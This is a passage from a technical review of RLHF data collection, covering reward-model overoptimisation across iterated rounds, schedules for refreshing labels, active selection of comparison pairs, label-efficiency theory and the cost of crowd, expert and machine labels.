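Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimization over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO, using a very weak KL penalty to give the policy plenty of room to overoptimize. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds, so the results depend less on luck than Ziegler's comparisons do.

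In the best setup, repeated labelling brought the proxy and gold rewards closer together with each round, and the policy earned a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. In the first round, the policy's gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao's formula instead predicts that every round adds as much as the first.

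#### Keeping the old labels

Wolf and colleagues compared reward models trained on all the labels collected so far, on only the latest 1,000, and on a sample from all rounds that kept the total constant. Using all the labels worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, this reward model had four times as many labels as the others, so its advantage may only reflect the amount of data. The benefit of extra data is probably larger here than for a commercial developer, because a reward model with only 1,000 labels has a lot to gain from 3,000 more.

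The version that used only the latest labels is more informative about freshness. Its fourth reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons as its first, yet the resulting policy did much better and avoided the collapse. The labels differed only in that they covered a later policy's responses. This result agrees with Bai's test on human labels, although Wolf and colleagues ran this version with four seeds instead of eight.

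They also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the smaller reward models, this worked about as well as using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling all the labels, but it requires scoring every policy sample with several models.

#### Where the next policy starts

Each new round of training also needs a starting policy. The most reliable choice was to return to the initial policy every time, as Bai and colleagues had done. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized a second time, and its average gold reward then never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which left later training little to select from.

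They also tried a compromise, starting each round from parameters partway between the previous round's starting and end points. This version improved steadily, especially with a larger reward model, but it could not correct the runs that had overoptimized badly.

These results fit poorly with Gao's formula, because distances add up only if each round continues from the last. If the policy is reset to its starting point, later reward models can guide it further, but it has to cover the early distance again. The experiments also put continued training at a disadvantage, because policies often trained well past their peak before the next round, whereas the formula assumes short rounds that stop before performance declines. A team that stopped each round early might do better by continuing than by resetting, but it would have to find the peak without a gold model.

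Going back to the start also has a drawback, because a programme of four rounds trains four policies and keeps only the last. If each run uses as many samples as a single-round project would, the programme uses four times as many samples in total, but the final policy learns directly from only a quarter of them. A ratio of samples to labels for the whole programme would therefore overstate how much optimization the final policy went through.

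### Four rounds of 1,000 or one round of 4,000

A team with a fixed budget needs to know whether several small rounds beat a single large one. Wolf and colleagues' main experiments do not settle this because they do not include a single round of 4,000 labels. Bai's equal-sized comparison favours spreading the labels over several policies, but it included only one such mixture.

Gao's formula implies that four rounds of 1,000 labels should gain four times as much as one round of 1,000. The square-root-log law implies that collecting all 4,000 labels in one round raises the ceiling by only about 9%. Several rounds therefore seem far better, though the fourfold gain assumes that every new policy has as much room to improve as the first one did.

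A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. With $p=1$, 1,000 labels can improve the quality of the policy's responses by at most 3.9 standard deviations. Suppose each round achieves this maximum gain and the new policy's responses vary around its new average.

- If they vary as much as before, four rounds gain 15.6 of the original standard deviations. One round of 4,000 labels gains at most 4.2.
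- If the variation halves after every round, four rounds gain 7.3, and 80% of that comes from the first two.
- If the new policy can only choose from the same fixed set of responses as the old one, the best response in that set limits the gain, however many rounds there are.

The second case looks most like Wolf's results, and it fits Bai's observation that policies lose variety during training. The third may describe simple tasks, such as making text sound positive, where Ziegler and colleagues saw no benefit from fresh labels. Collecting labels in several rounds should help most when the trained policy can write responses that the initial policy would almost never produce.

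The labels also have to remain informative. If near-ties become more common with each round, as they did for Llama 2, a label in the fourth round improves the reward model less than a label in the first, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ will change between rounds, although Gao's formula requires them to be constant.

#### What a single collection would have to cover

Formal results on offline labelling explain why one large round can be inefficient. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study a setting in which people's preferences need not follow from a single score. They prove that, with $n$ labels, the trained policy's shortfall from the ideal is at most proportional to

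$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how wrong the learned preference model can be on the ideal policy's responses with how wrong it is on the labelled ones. If $C$ is 100 times larger, the team needs 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

Ye and colleagues expect $C$ to be enormous for language models. In Bai's experiments, the policy moved more than 25 nats from its starting point, so a typical response from the trained policy was about $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, times as likely as under the initial policy. A labelled set drawn from the initial policy would contain almost no responses like it.

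But $C$ measures errors, and an unfamiliar response does not always produce a large one. A preference model that has learned to favour accurate summaries may also judge a new kind of accurate summary correctly. Since offline labelling often works in practice, the true coefficient must often be far smaller than the ratio of probabilities suggests. The argument is therefore less useful for predicting when offline labelling will fail than for explaining why it can.

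#### How many rounds, and how large

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse training in $T$ rounds of $m$ labels each. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $q$ known features of a response, such as accuracy or politeness, and that the labels tell the team what the weights are. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable result, leaving aside constant factors, the team needs

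$$m=\frac{q}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},\qquad T\ge q\log T$$

The constant $\gamma$ is smaller when rewards can be more extreme, because many comparisons then have an obvious winner and convey little information.

With ten features, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives 25,000 labels per round and 36 rounds. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the labels per round to 100,000 but leaves the number of rounds at 36. In this theory, the number of rounds depends only on how complex the reward is, and the desired accuracy determines the number of labels in each round.

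The number of rounds is bounded because each round reduces the reward model's uncertainty about some combination of features, and ten features allow only a limited number of independent combinations. The guarantee also requires the team to choose some responses because the reward model is uncertain about them. Xiong and colleagues show that if existing labels already cover good responses well, the team can use a simpler method and draw one response in each pair from a fixed reference policy.

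The figure of 36 rounds is not a practical recommendation, because the theorem covers the worst case and nobody can count the features of a real reward model in this way. The projects described here used between two and about fifteen rounds. The result is more useful for deciding how to use a larger budget. Once a team has enough rounds to find out which qualities matter, it should probably make each round larger instead of adding more rounds.

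### Feedback updated every 100 steps

When a machine supplies the feedback, collecting fresh labels takes little effort, and researchers can compare schedules directly. In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a document collection. The agent can ask for feedback during a search, and the same model then acts as critic, writing a short comment on what has gone wrong and what to try next. The agent's reward depends mainly on whether its final answer matches an answer key. The critic learns from pairs of its own comments, one from a search that succeeded and the other from a similar search that failed.

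The method uses no human labels after the initial setup, and its critic writes advice instead of scores, so it has no direct equivalent of samples per label. But the critic has the same problem as a reward model, because the agent's mistakes change as it learns. Early in training, the critic often commented on misread results and on people or places the agent had confused. Later, it more often commented on repeated queries and unnecessary searches.

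Liu and colleagues trained the agent in five rounds, each with 100 steps of reinforcement learning followed by an update to the critic. They also tried two other ways of dividing the same 500 steps. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

| Policy steps between critic updates | Critic updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 49.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 52.5% |
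| 250 | 2 | 49.9% |

The most frequent updates gave the worst result, by a small margin. Shorter intervals leave fewer recent searches for the critic to learn from. The agent and critic also share all their parameters, so every update to the critic disturbs the agent. Either effect could explain the result, but Liu and colleagues did not test them separately.

The differences are also small compared with the likely error. Each question set has only 125 to 500 questions, so the standard error of an average is about one percentage point, before allowing for variation between training runs. An agent trained with the same reinforcement learning method but no separate critic updates got 51.9% right, better than two of the three schedules. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that more frequent updates are always better, but it does not establish that 100 steps is the right interval.

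Another of their tests gives better evidence that feedback goes out of date. The researchers paired agents with critics from different rounds and tested them on one set of questions. From the third round onwards, each agent did best with the critic from its own round. The last critic was not the best for every agent, so the result can't be explained by later critics simply being better. For the final agent, replacing the original critic with the latest one raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.0%.

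Human labelling probably calls for longer intervals than these, because every new batch needs recruitment, instructions and quality checks. A fixed timetable also doesn't adjust to how fast the policy is changing, unlike Ye and Benton's rule of waiting until the proxy stops being a good guide. A simpler version of that rule would collect labels whenever the policy has moved a set distance from the version that generated the last batch. This would use few labels when the policy had almost stopped changing, but it would miss changes in users' prompts, which a fixed timetable would eventually pick up.

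## Choosing which outputs to label

Besides deciding when to collect labels, a team has to decide which outputs people should compare. Usually the policy generates a few responses to a prompt and a labeller compares them, however similar they are. But generating a response costs far less than paying someone to judge it. The policy could generate 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and the team could send only the most informative pair to a labeller. If the reward model learns more from each label this way, the same number of labels can support more policy training.

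Christiano and colleagues tried choosing which outputs to label in their Atari experiments, before the idea was used on language models. They picked clips that several reward models ranked differently, and found that this made training worse on some tasks. Researchers later reported that methods for language models cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, and a team at Google DeepMind has now reported a much larger reduction.

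### Four procedures at Google DeepMind

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one comparison per prompt in batches of 64. They tested four procedures:

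- Offline labelling collects every comparison on the initial policy's responses, then trains a reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic labelling does the same in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. After each round, it retrains both models from their starting parameters on all the labels so far.
- Online labelling adjusts both models after every batch of 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to online labelling, and uses it to choose the pair for each comparison.

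All the comparisons came from a simulated rater, a reward model trained on real human choices and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the policy. The rater scored both responses, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew its choice at random with that probability. The same rater was used to calculate each trained policy's win rate, which was the rater's average probability of preferring that policy's responses to the initial policy's on 1,000 further prompts.

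### One step of the online loop

Each step of online labelling starts with 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each, 1,024 in all, and the rater compares two of the 16 for every prompt. These 64 labels update the reward model, which then scores all 16 responses to each prompt. The policy learns from the pair that the rater compared and from the pair formed by the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

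The policy then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which the rater never sees. This time it learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and from the second-highest and second-lowest. One step therefore uses 64 labels, 2,048 policy samples and two policy updates:

$$\frac{2\times 64\times 16}{64}=32\ \text{samples per label},\qquad \frac{64}{2}=32\ \text{labels per update}$$

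At most four of every 16 responses, or eight per label, directly affect the policy's parameters. The other responses still matter because the best and worst of 16 usually differ more than two random ones do.

For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the strength of the push on the policy is

$$s=p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ would win. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the better response gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With $\epsilon$ at a made-up value of 0.01, the pushes become +0.21 and −0.19.

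Without this small positive term, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, the policy improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented this collapse, but gave worse final results. Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that pushing down the probability of a bad response does not control where that probability goes, and some of it may go to even worse text. With the nudge, the pushes on each pair add up to slightly more than zero, which draws the policy back towards text it already writes.

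### Pairs that divide 100 reward models

Online labelling picks the two responses for the rater at random, whereas information-directed exploration picks them using an ensemble of 100 small networks, or heads, on top of the reward model's shared body. Each head has a fixed part with random parameters and a part that learns from the labels. On familiar kinds of response, the learned parts compensate for the random ones and the heads make similar predictions. On unfamiliar kinds, their predictions still differ. The extra parameters are less than 5% of the total, so the ensemble takes far less computing than 100 complete reward models.

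For each prompt, the method sends the rater the pair with the greatest variance in predicted choice:

$$\max_{y,y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_z\big[p_z(y\succ y')\big]$$

where $p_z$ is the probability according to head $z$. Suppose half the heads give a response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half was closer. If all 100 heads say 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The heads agree that the pair is a toss-up, so the method would not spend a label on it.

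In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

Asghari and colleagues directly measured a more than tenfold reduction in the number of labels needed. With information-directed exploration, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline labelling reached with 200,000.

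They also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a saving of a thousand times. That figure comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to $n^{b/b_0-1}$, where $b_0$ is the value of $b$ for offline labelling. For the saving to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times $b_0$. If $b$ were 1.8 times $b_0$, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 230.

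The tenfold saving is a result, but the thousandfold saving is best read as a guess about the shape of two curves. It extrapolates to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the offline runs used, with a formula that assumes both win rates eventually approach 100%. If offline labelling levelled off at a lower win rate, as Hou's experiments suggest it might, no number of offline labels would match the other method and the ratio would be meaningless.

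#### What else differed between the runs

The tenfold figure compares the first procedure with the last, and these differ in more than the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues report that all three alternatives did much better than offline labelling, but they do not quantify what selection adds to online labelling alone.

The offline method also seems to have had far fewer samples to learn from. Its policy wrote two responses per prompt, so if its training batches also held 64 prompts, it used about two samples per label. At that rate, it would have used 400,000 samples with 200,000 labels, while the winning information-directed run used 640,000, or 60% more, with only 20,000 labels. The offline method might have done considerably better if it had also written 16 responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. Periodic labelling doesn't help at a budget of 20,000 labels either,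 since it collects its first fresh labels only after 25,600.

The simulated rater has most of the limitations of Gao's gold model, although its choices were noisy. Asghari and colleagues argue that a much larger model's preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. That is reasonable, but they tested only one policy size. The policy and rater also both come from Google, so this rater may have been unusually easy for the reward model to imitate.

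Other laboratories will find the result hard to check because the prompts are internal and the paper's stated aim is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results".

The online loop would also be slow with human raters. Twenty thousand labels in batches of 64 make 313 steps, and each step has to wait for its labels. If 64 people work in parallel and each comparison takes five minutes, the waiting adds up to about 26 hours. If each comparison takes an hour, it adds up to nearly eight 40-hour weeks.

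### When random pairs do as well

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that results depend heavily on the selection rule. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Their method selected prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then pairs of responses whose implied rewards differed most. It did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

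Selection did help a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness. With one judge, the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points when it trained with random pairs, mostly because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with selected pairs. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and Asghari's team found that methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, could not compete with its own method.

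Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared a broader set of selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, a rule chose two, and a language model judged them. The researchers used each set of labels both to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table shows the gain in benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the starting model.

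| How the rule chooses a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which response wins | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest quality gap that the uncertainty allows | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One response sampled as good, one as bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. Choosing the most uncertain pair, which is close to DeepMind's rule, was therefore clearly worse than random choice for DPO and about equal to it for reward models. The two rules that favored pairs with large quality gaps did best for both. DPO produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the original, unselected dataset.

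A pair that is useful for training the policy may not be useful for training the reward model. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs, so it benefits from a clear contrast between good and bad responses. In DeepMind's method, the rater labels uncertain pairs, but the policy also trains on high- and low-scoring pairs that need no label. This may be why choosing uncertain pairs worked for DeepMind but failed here. Large gaps between responses were also easier to find among 30 different models than they would be among 16 responses from one policy.

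### Uncertainty that a comparison cannot resolve

Theoretical work helps explain why a sensible-looking rule can waste labels. Many algorithms explore optimistically, treating an uncertain response as if it were as good as the evidence allows. This works well when trying a response reveals its reward, but a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, illustrate the problem with three possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have 0. If the first comparison does not include A, the data are still consistent with B and C each being much better than A. An optimistic policy therefore favours both and compares them with each other. More labels give a more precise estimate that B and C are equal, but no information about how either compares with A.

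Li and Yan prove that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying half a reward unit below the best achievable result for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that is about 240 million comparisons to choose among three responses.

Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy doesn't reliably solve this, because if the reference is poor, the new response nearly always wins and the label cannot separate a good response from an excellent one. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, so the standard of comparison rises with training. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a hundred times as many rounds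 would multiply the total by about 11, so the average per round would fall to about a ninth. The proof covers a fixed list of responses without prompts, which is far simpler than language.

DeepMind's rule should be less prone to this trap because it measures uncertainty about each particular comparison. After enough labels on B and C, the heads' predictions for that pair would converge, and pairs that include A would have more variance. But the rule can select A only if A is among the 16 responses, which will rarely happen once the policy has almost stopped generating it.

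#### How many labels a set of comparisons needs

Wide uncertainty can also be harmless. Suppose the estimated difference between two scores is 3, give or take 2, and for another pair it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose labelling the pair with the largest value of

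$$D(z)-|\hat m(z)|$$

where $\hat m(z)$ is the estimated score difference for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is its margin of error. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the label goes to the second.

For a related but more elaborate algorithm, they prove the first guarantee in this setting that depends on how hard the actual comparisons are. Apart from logarithmic factors and some setup costs, the number of labels needed to predict every winner correctly is proportional to

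$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_z\frac{v_\lambda(z)}{m(z)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of labels given to each pair, $m(z)$ is the true score difference, and $v_\lambda(z)$ is the variance of its estimate, scaled to one label. A pair needs more labels if its two scores are close or if labels on other pairs give little information about it. Zhao and Jun also show that no algorithm can do much better, as long as no preference is too lopsided.

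Zhao and Jun's simple rule can require far fewer labels when only a few comparisons are hard. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small score difference of $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a difference of 1. A rule based only on the width of the uncertainty spreads its labels evenly and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$, while theirs needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. On Anthropic's public comparisons, their rule also produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, although they trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model.

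This theory treats a mistake on a near-tie as just as serious as any other. For policy training it usually matters less, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses barely affects quality. People also disagree most about near-ties. That may be why Melikidze's rules did well by favoring large gaps. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

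Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to select pairs for DPO from a large pool before labelling starts. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on how well the chosen pairs reveal the parameters that matter to the policy, so a team can select the pairs that best reveal those parameters. The method suits commercial labelling, which usually needs a complete batch in advance.

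Results of this kind generally assume either that the reward has a simple formula or that a complicated reward model can be approximated by a simple one near its current estimate. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

### Asking raters less often

If each pair were chosen based on the previous answer, raters would always have to be available. The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids this by requesting labels in batches. It collects pairs of attempts at a task until labelling them would increase its total information, on a standard measure, by a set proportion. It then selects the most informative pairs and sends them to raters together, so several people can work in parallel.

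Each batch multiplies the information by at least $1+C$, where $C$ is a constant that the team chooses, and information grows slowly. The number of batches over $T$ rounds is therefore at most

$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\left(1+\frac{cT}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $c$ depends on their scale. With $d=10$, $C=1$ and $c=1$, 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 batches, and a million rounds need about 166. The guarantee on the total shortfall worsens by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$, or 1.4 in this example.

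Waiting reduces the number of interruptions but not necessarily the number of labels. In the worst case, any algorithm with this kind of guarantee needs labels in proportion to $T$. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues needed far fewer in their experiment, where a policy trained with selected labels balanced a pole on a simulated cart about as well as one trained with the true reward. However, the preferences were synthetic, and the task is one of the simplest in reinforcement learning.

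### Buying a fifth of the answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a label is the correct answer to a problem rather than a comparison. A program checks the policy's final answers against it, so one label scores every response to that problem. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked how well a policy could learn mathematics if they obtained correct answers for only some of the problems.

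For the remaining problems, the policy's most common answer can be used in place of the correct one. Training on these majority answers alone worked at first and then failed, because the policy was trained on its own wrong answers and repeated them more often. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted to label the problems where the majority answer was wrong and correcting it would change training most. They measured the size of a correction by the distance between the training signal from the true answer and the signal from the majority answer.

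Suppose five of eight responses agree on an answer. If that answer is wrong and two of the other three responses are right, the distance is 5.3, because the label penalises the five and rewards the two. If all eight are wrong, the distance is 2.8, because the label can only cancel the reward the five would have received. If the five are right, the label changes nothing and the distance is zero.

Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the distance using features such as response lengths and the spread of answers. Their method, CARE, trains on the majority answer where it looks reliable, requests the true answer where a correction looks most valuable, and drops the other problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

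| Answers used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where responses disagree most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE achieved between 55% and 88% of the improvement that came from using all of them. Random selection achieved almost none. For the smallest model, 40% of the labels were enough to match full labelling.

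Much of CARE's advantage probably comes from the problems it drops. The other 20% methods kept every unreliable majority answer in training, and they improved when the researchers removed the unlabelled problems. Even a version that used the true distances to choose which problems to label did worse than CARE, scoring 39.5% on the largest model, because it also kept the remaining wrong answers. When labels are scarce, leaving out samples with untrustworthy rewards may matter as much as choosing the right ones to label.

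### Chosen labels and ordinary outputs

Pairs selected by a rule are less representative of the policy's usual outputs than random pairs, because they contain more of whatever the rule selects for. A reward model's accuracy on selected pairs therefore does not indicate its accuracy in ordinary use, and a model trained on them may learn too little about common outputs.

Zhao and Jun demonstrate this with 60 easy synthetic comparisons and 40 hard ones that all resemble one another. A rule that always labelled the closest pair used most of its labels on the hard group, leaving many easy pairs uncertain. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer comparisons than random selection. Melikidze's experiments include an example with real models. Always pairing a large Qwen model's response with a small one's gave the best DPO results, with a gain of 0.137, but the resulting reward model gained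 only 0.100, about a third as much as with random pairs. The researchers attribute the reward model's smaller gain to a lack of variety.

Selection by disagreement, like any ensemble method, can also miss errors common to all 100 heads, because the rater is unlikely to see the pairs that would expose them. Such errors are more likely here because the heads share most of their network. CARE may have a similar weakness, because its classifiers learn from the answers it requests, and it requests them mainly where it already predicts that the majority is probably wrong.

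A team that selects pairs at random with known, unequal probabilities can correct for the imbalance afterwards by giving more weight to the kinds of pair it rarely chose. This works with Han's method, which draws pairs from a probability distribution. Weighting cannot correct for a rule that always takes the top-ranked pair, because some kinds of pair then have no chance of being selected.

The random sample that can reveal an out-of-date reward model can also reveal when selection has gone wrong. If a team reserves a tenth of 20,000 labels for this sample, the standard error is about one percentage point. A tenth of 300 expert labels is only 30, which gives a standard error of about eight points, so a project with few labels has to reserve a much larger share of them.

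## The price and quality of labels

Whether a project can afford 300 labels or a million depends mainly on their price. The cost of a training run is roughly

$$C=L\,c_L+S\,c_S+kF$$

Here $L$ is the number of labels and $c_L$ is the price of one. $S$ is the number of policy samples, and $c_S$ is the computing cost of generating, scoring and training on one. Each of the $k$ rounds also has a fixed cost $F$, which covers training the raters, checking their work, retraining the models and any time the team spends waiting.

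### What people charge for a judgement

Few developers publish what they pay for labels. Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He says a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, but gives no price per label.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) provides one of the few public figures for the price of labels. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace made 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses, which cost $1,000 in total, or 17 cents per judgement. The workers earned $18 an hour, so each judgement took at most 33 seconds on average.

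Expert comparisons take far longer, from a few minutes to over an hour. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs about $8 and an hour-long one costs $100.

A usable label costs more than the purchase price once discarded labels are counted. Lambert expects teams to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because they are still settling the instructions with the vendor. A team that pays for six equal batches and discards two pays 50% more for each label it keeps.

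Checking the labels also adds to the cost. Ziegler's practice of sending 5% of questions to five labellers each raises the cost of labelling by 20%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the underlying problem as moral hazard, because careful work takes effort and the company cannot directly observe how careful the annotator was. Preference questions also often have no correct answer to check against.

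### Which cost dominates

The table assumes a project with 50,000 labels, 500,000 samples and four rounds. It also assumes that each sample costs 5 cents and that each round has a fixed cost of $30,000 with human raters or $5,000 with a machine judge (a language model that compares responses).

| Source of labels | Labels | Samples | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd comparisons at $1 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $120,000 | $195,000 |
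| Expert reviews at $100 | $5,000,000 | $25,000 | $120,000 | $5,145,000 |
| Machine judge at 1 cent | $500 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,500 |

The largest expense is the rounds when crowd workers do the labeling, the labels when experts do it, and the samples when a machine judge does it. The totals depend on the assumptions, but two simple rules show when the ranking of these expenses changes.

The labels in a round cost more than the round's fixed cost, $F$, when the round collects more than $F/c_L$ of them, where $c_L$ is the price of one label. With these figures, that threshold is 30,000 crowd labels or 300 expert labels. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 averaged about 100,000 comparisons, so at a dollar each, labels would have been the larger expense.

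Samples cost more in total than labels when the number of samples per label exceeds $c_L/c_S$, the cost of a label divided by the cost of a sample. This ratio is 20 for crowd labels and 2,000 for expert labels. Christiano's Atari runs had 364 clips per label, but a label cost about 520 times as much as generating and training on a clip, so labels were the larger expense.

The cost of extra rounds therefore matters much less in an expert project. Doubling the number of rounds in the table costs $120,000, which is the price of 1,200 expert labels, or 2.4% of the set. At crowd-worker prices, the same money would buy more than twice as many labels as the whole set contains. In an expert project, the accuracy of the reward model will also usually limit the number of samples per label before the cost of computing does.

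### A million cheap labels or 10,000 expensive ones

A million dollars buys 1,000,000 labels at $1 or 10,000 at $100. Under the square-root-log bound with $p=1$, which ignores any limit on how far the policy moves, the ceilings on the gain in quality are

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2{,}000{,}001)}\approx5.39\sigma\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\sqrt{2\log(20{,}001)}\approx4.45\sigma$$

The smaller set's ceiling is only 17% lower, although it has a hundredth of the labels.

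Now suppose that the expensive labels follow the true standard exactly, while the cheap ones follow a different standard that has a correlation of $\rho$ with it. If the two standards are jointly normal, a response that is $z$ standard deviations above average on the cheap standard is, on average, $\rho z$ above average on the true one. The ceiling for the cheap labels is then $5.39\rho\sigma$. At $\rho=0.9$ it is 4.8σ and the cheap labels win, but at 0.7 it is 3.8σ and they lose. The two options are equal at

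$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\log(20{,}001)}{\log(2{,}000{,}001)}}\approx0.83$$

Agreement is easier to measure than correlation. If scores under two standards are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, both standards rank a random pair in the same order with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so a correlation of 0.83 corresponds to agreement on 81% of pairs.

The table shows how the break-even correlation depends on the budget and on $p$, the share of labelled responses relevant to a given prompt.

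| Budget | Labels at $1 | Labels at $100 | Break-even, $p=1$ | Break-even, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| $1 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| $10 million | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Extra labels add less and less as budgets grow, so label quality becomes more important. The number of labels matters more when few of them carry over from one prompt to another.

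### Where the calculation could go wrong

To use the full million cheap labels, the team must let the policy move about 14.5 nats from its starting point, compared with 9.9 for the expensive ones. If the team stops at 9.9 nats or earlier, both kinds of label have the same ceiling, and the expensive labels are better at any correlation below 1.

The calculation also assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed. With skewed rewards like those Aouad and colleagues found, extra labels add less and the break-even correlation rises. If the upper tail were exponential, very good responses would be more common and the break-even correlation would fall to about 0.7.

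A more serious problem is that the correlation may vary with quality. A crowd worker can probably recognise a hopeless legal memo but may not be able to tell a competent one from an excellent one. The correlation could then be above 0.83 over all memos but close to zero among the best ones, which policy training selects. Anyone estimating $\rho$ should therefore measure it on good responses.

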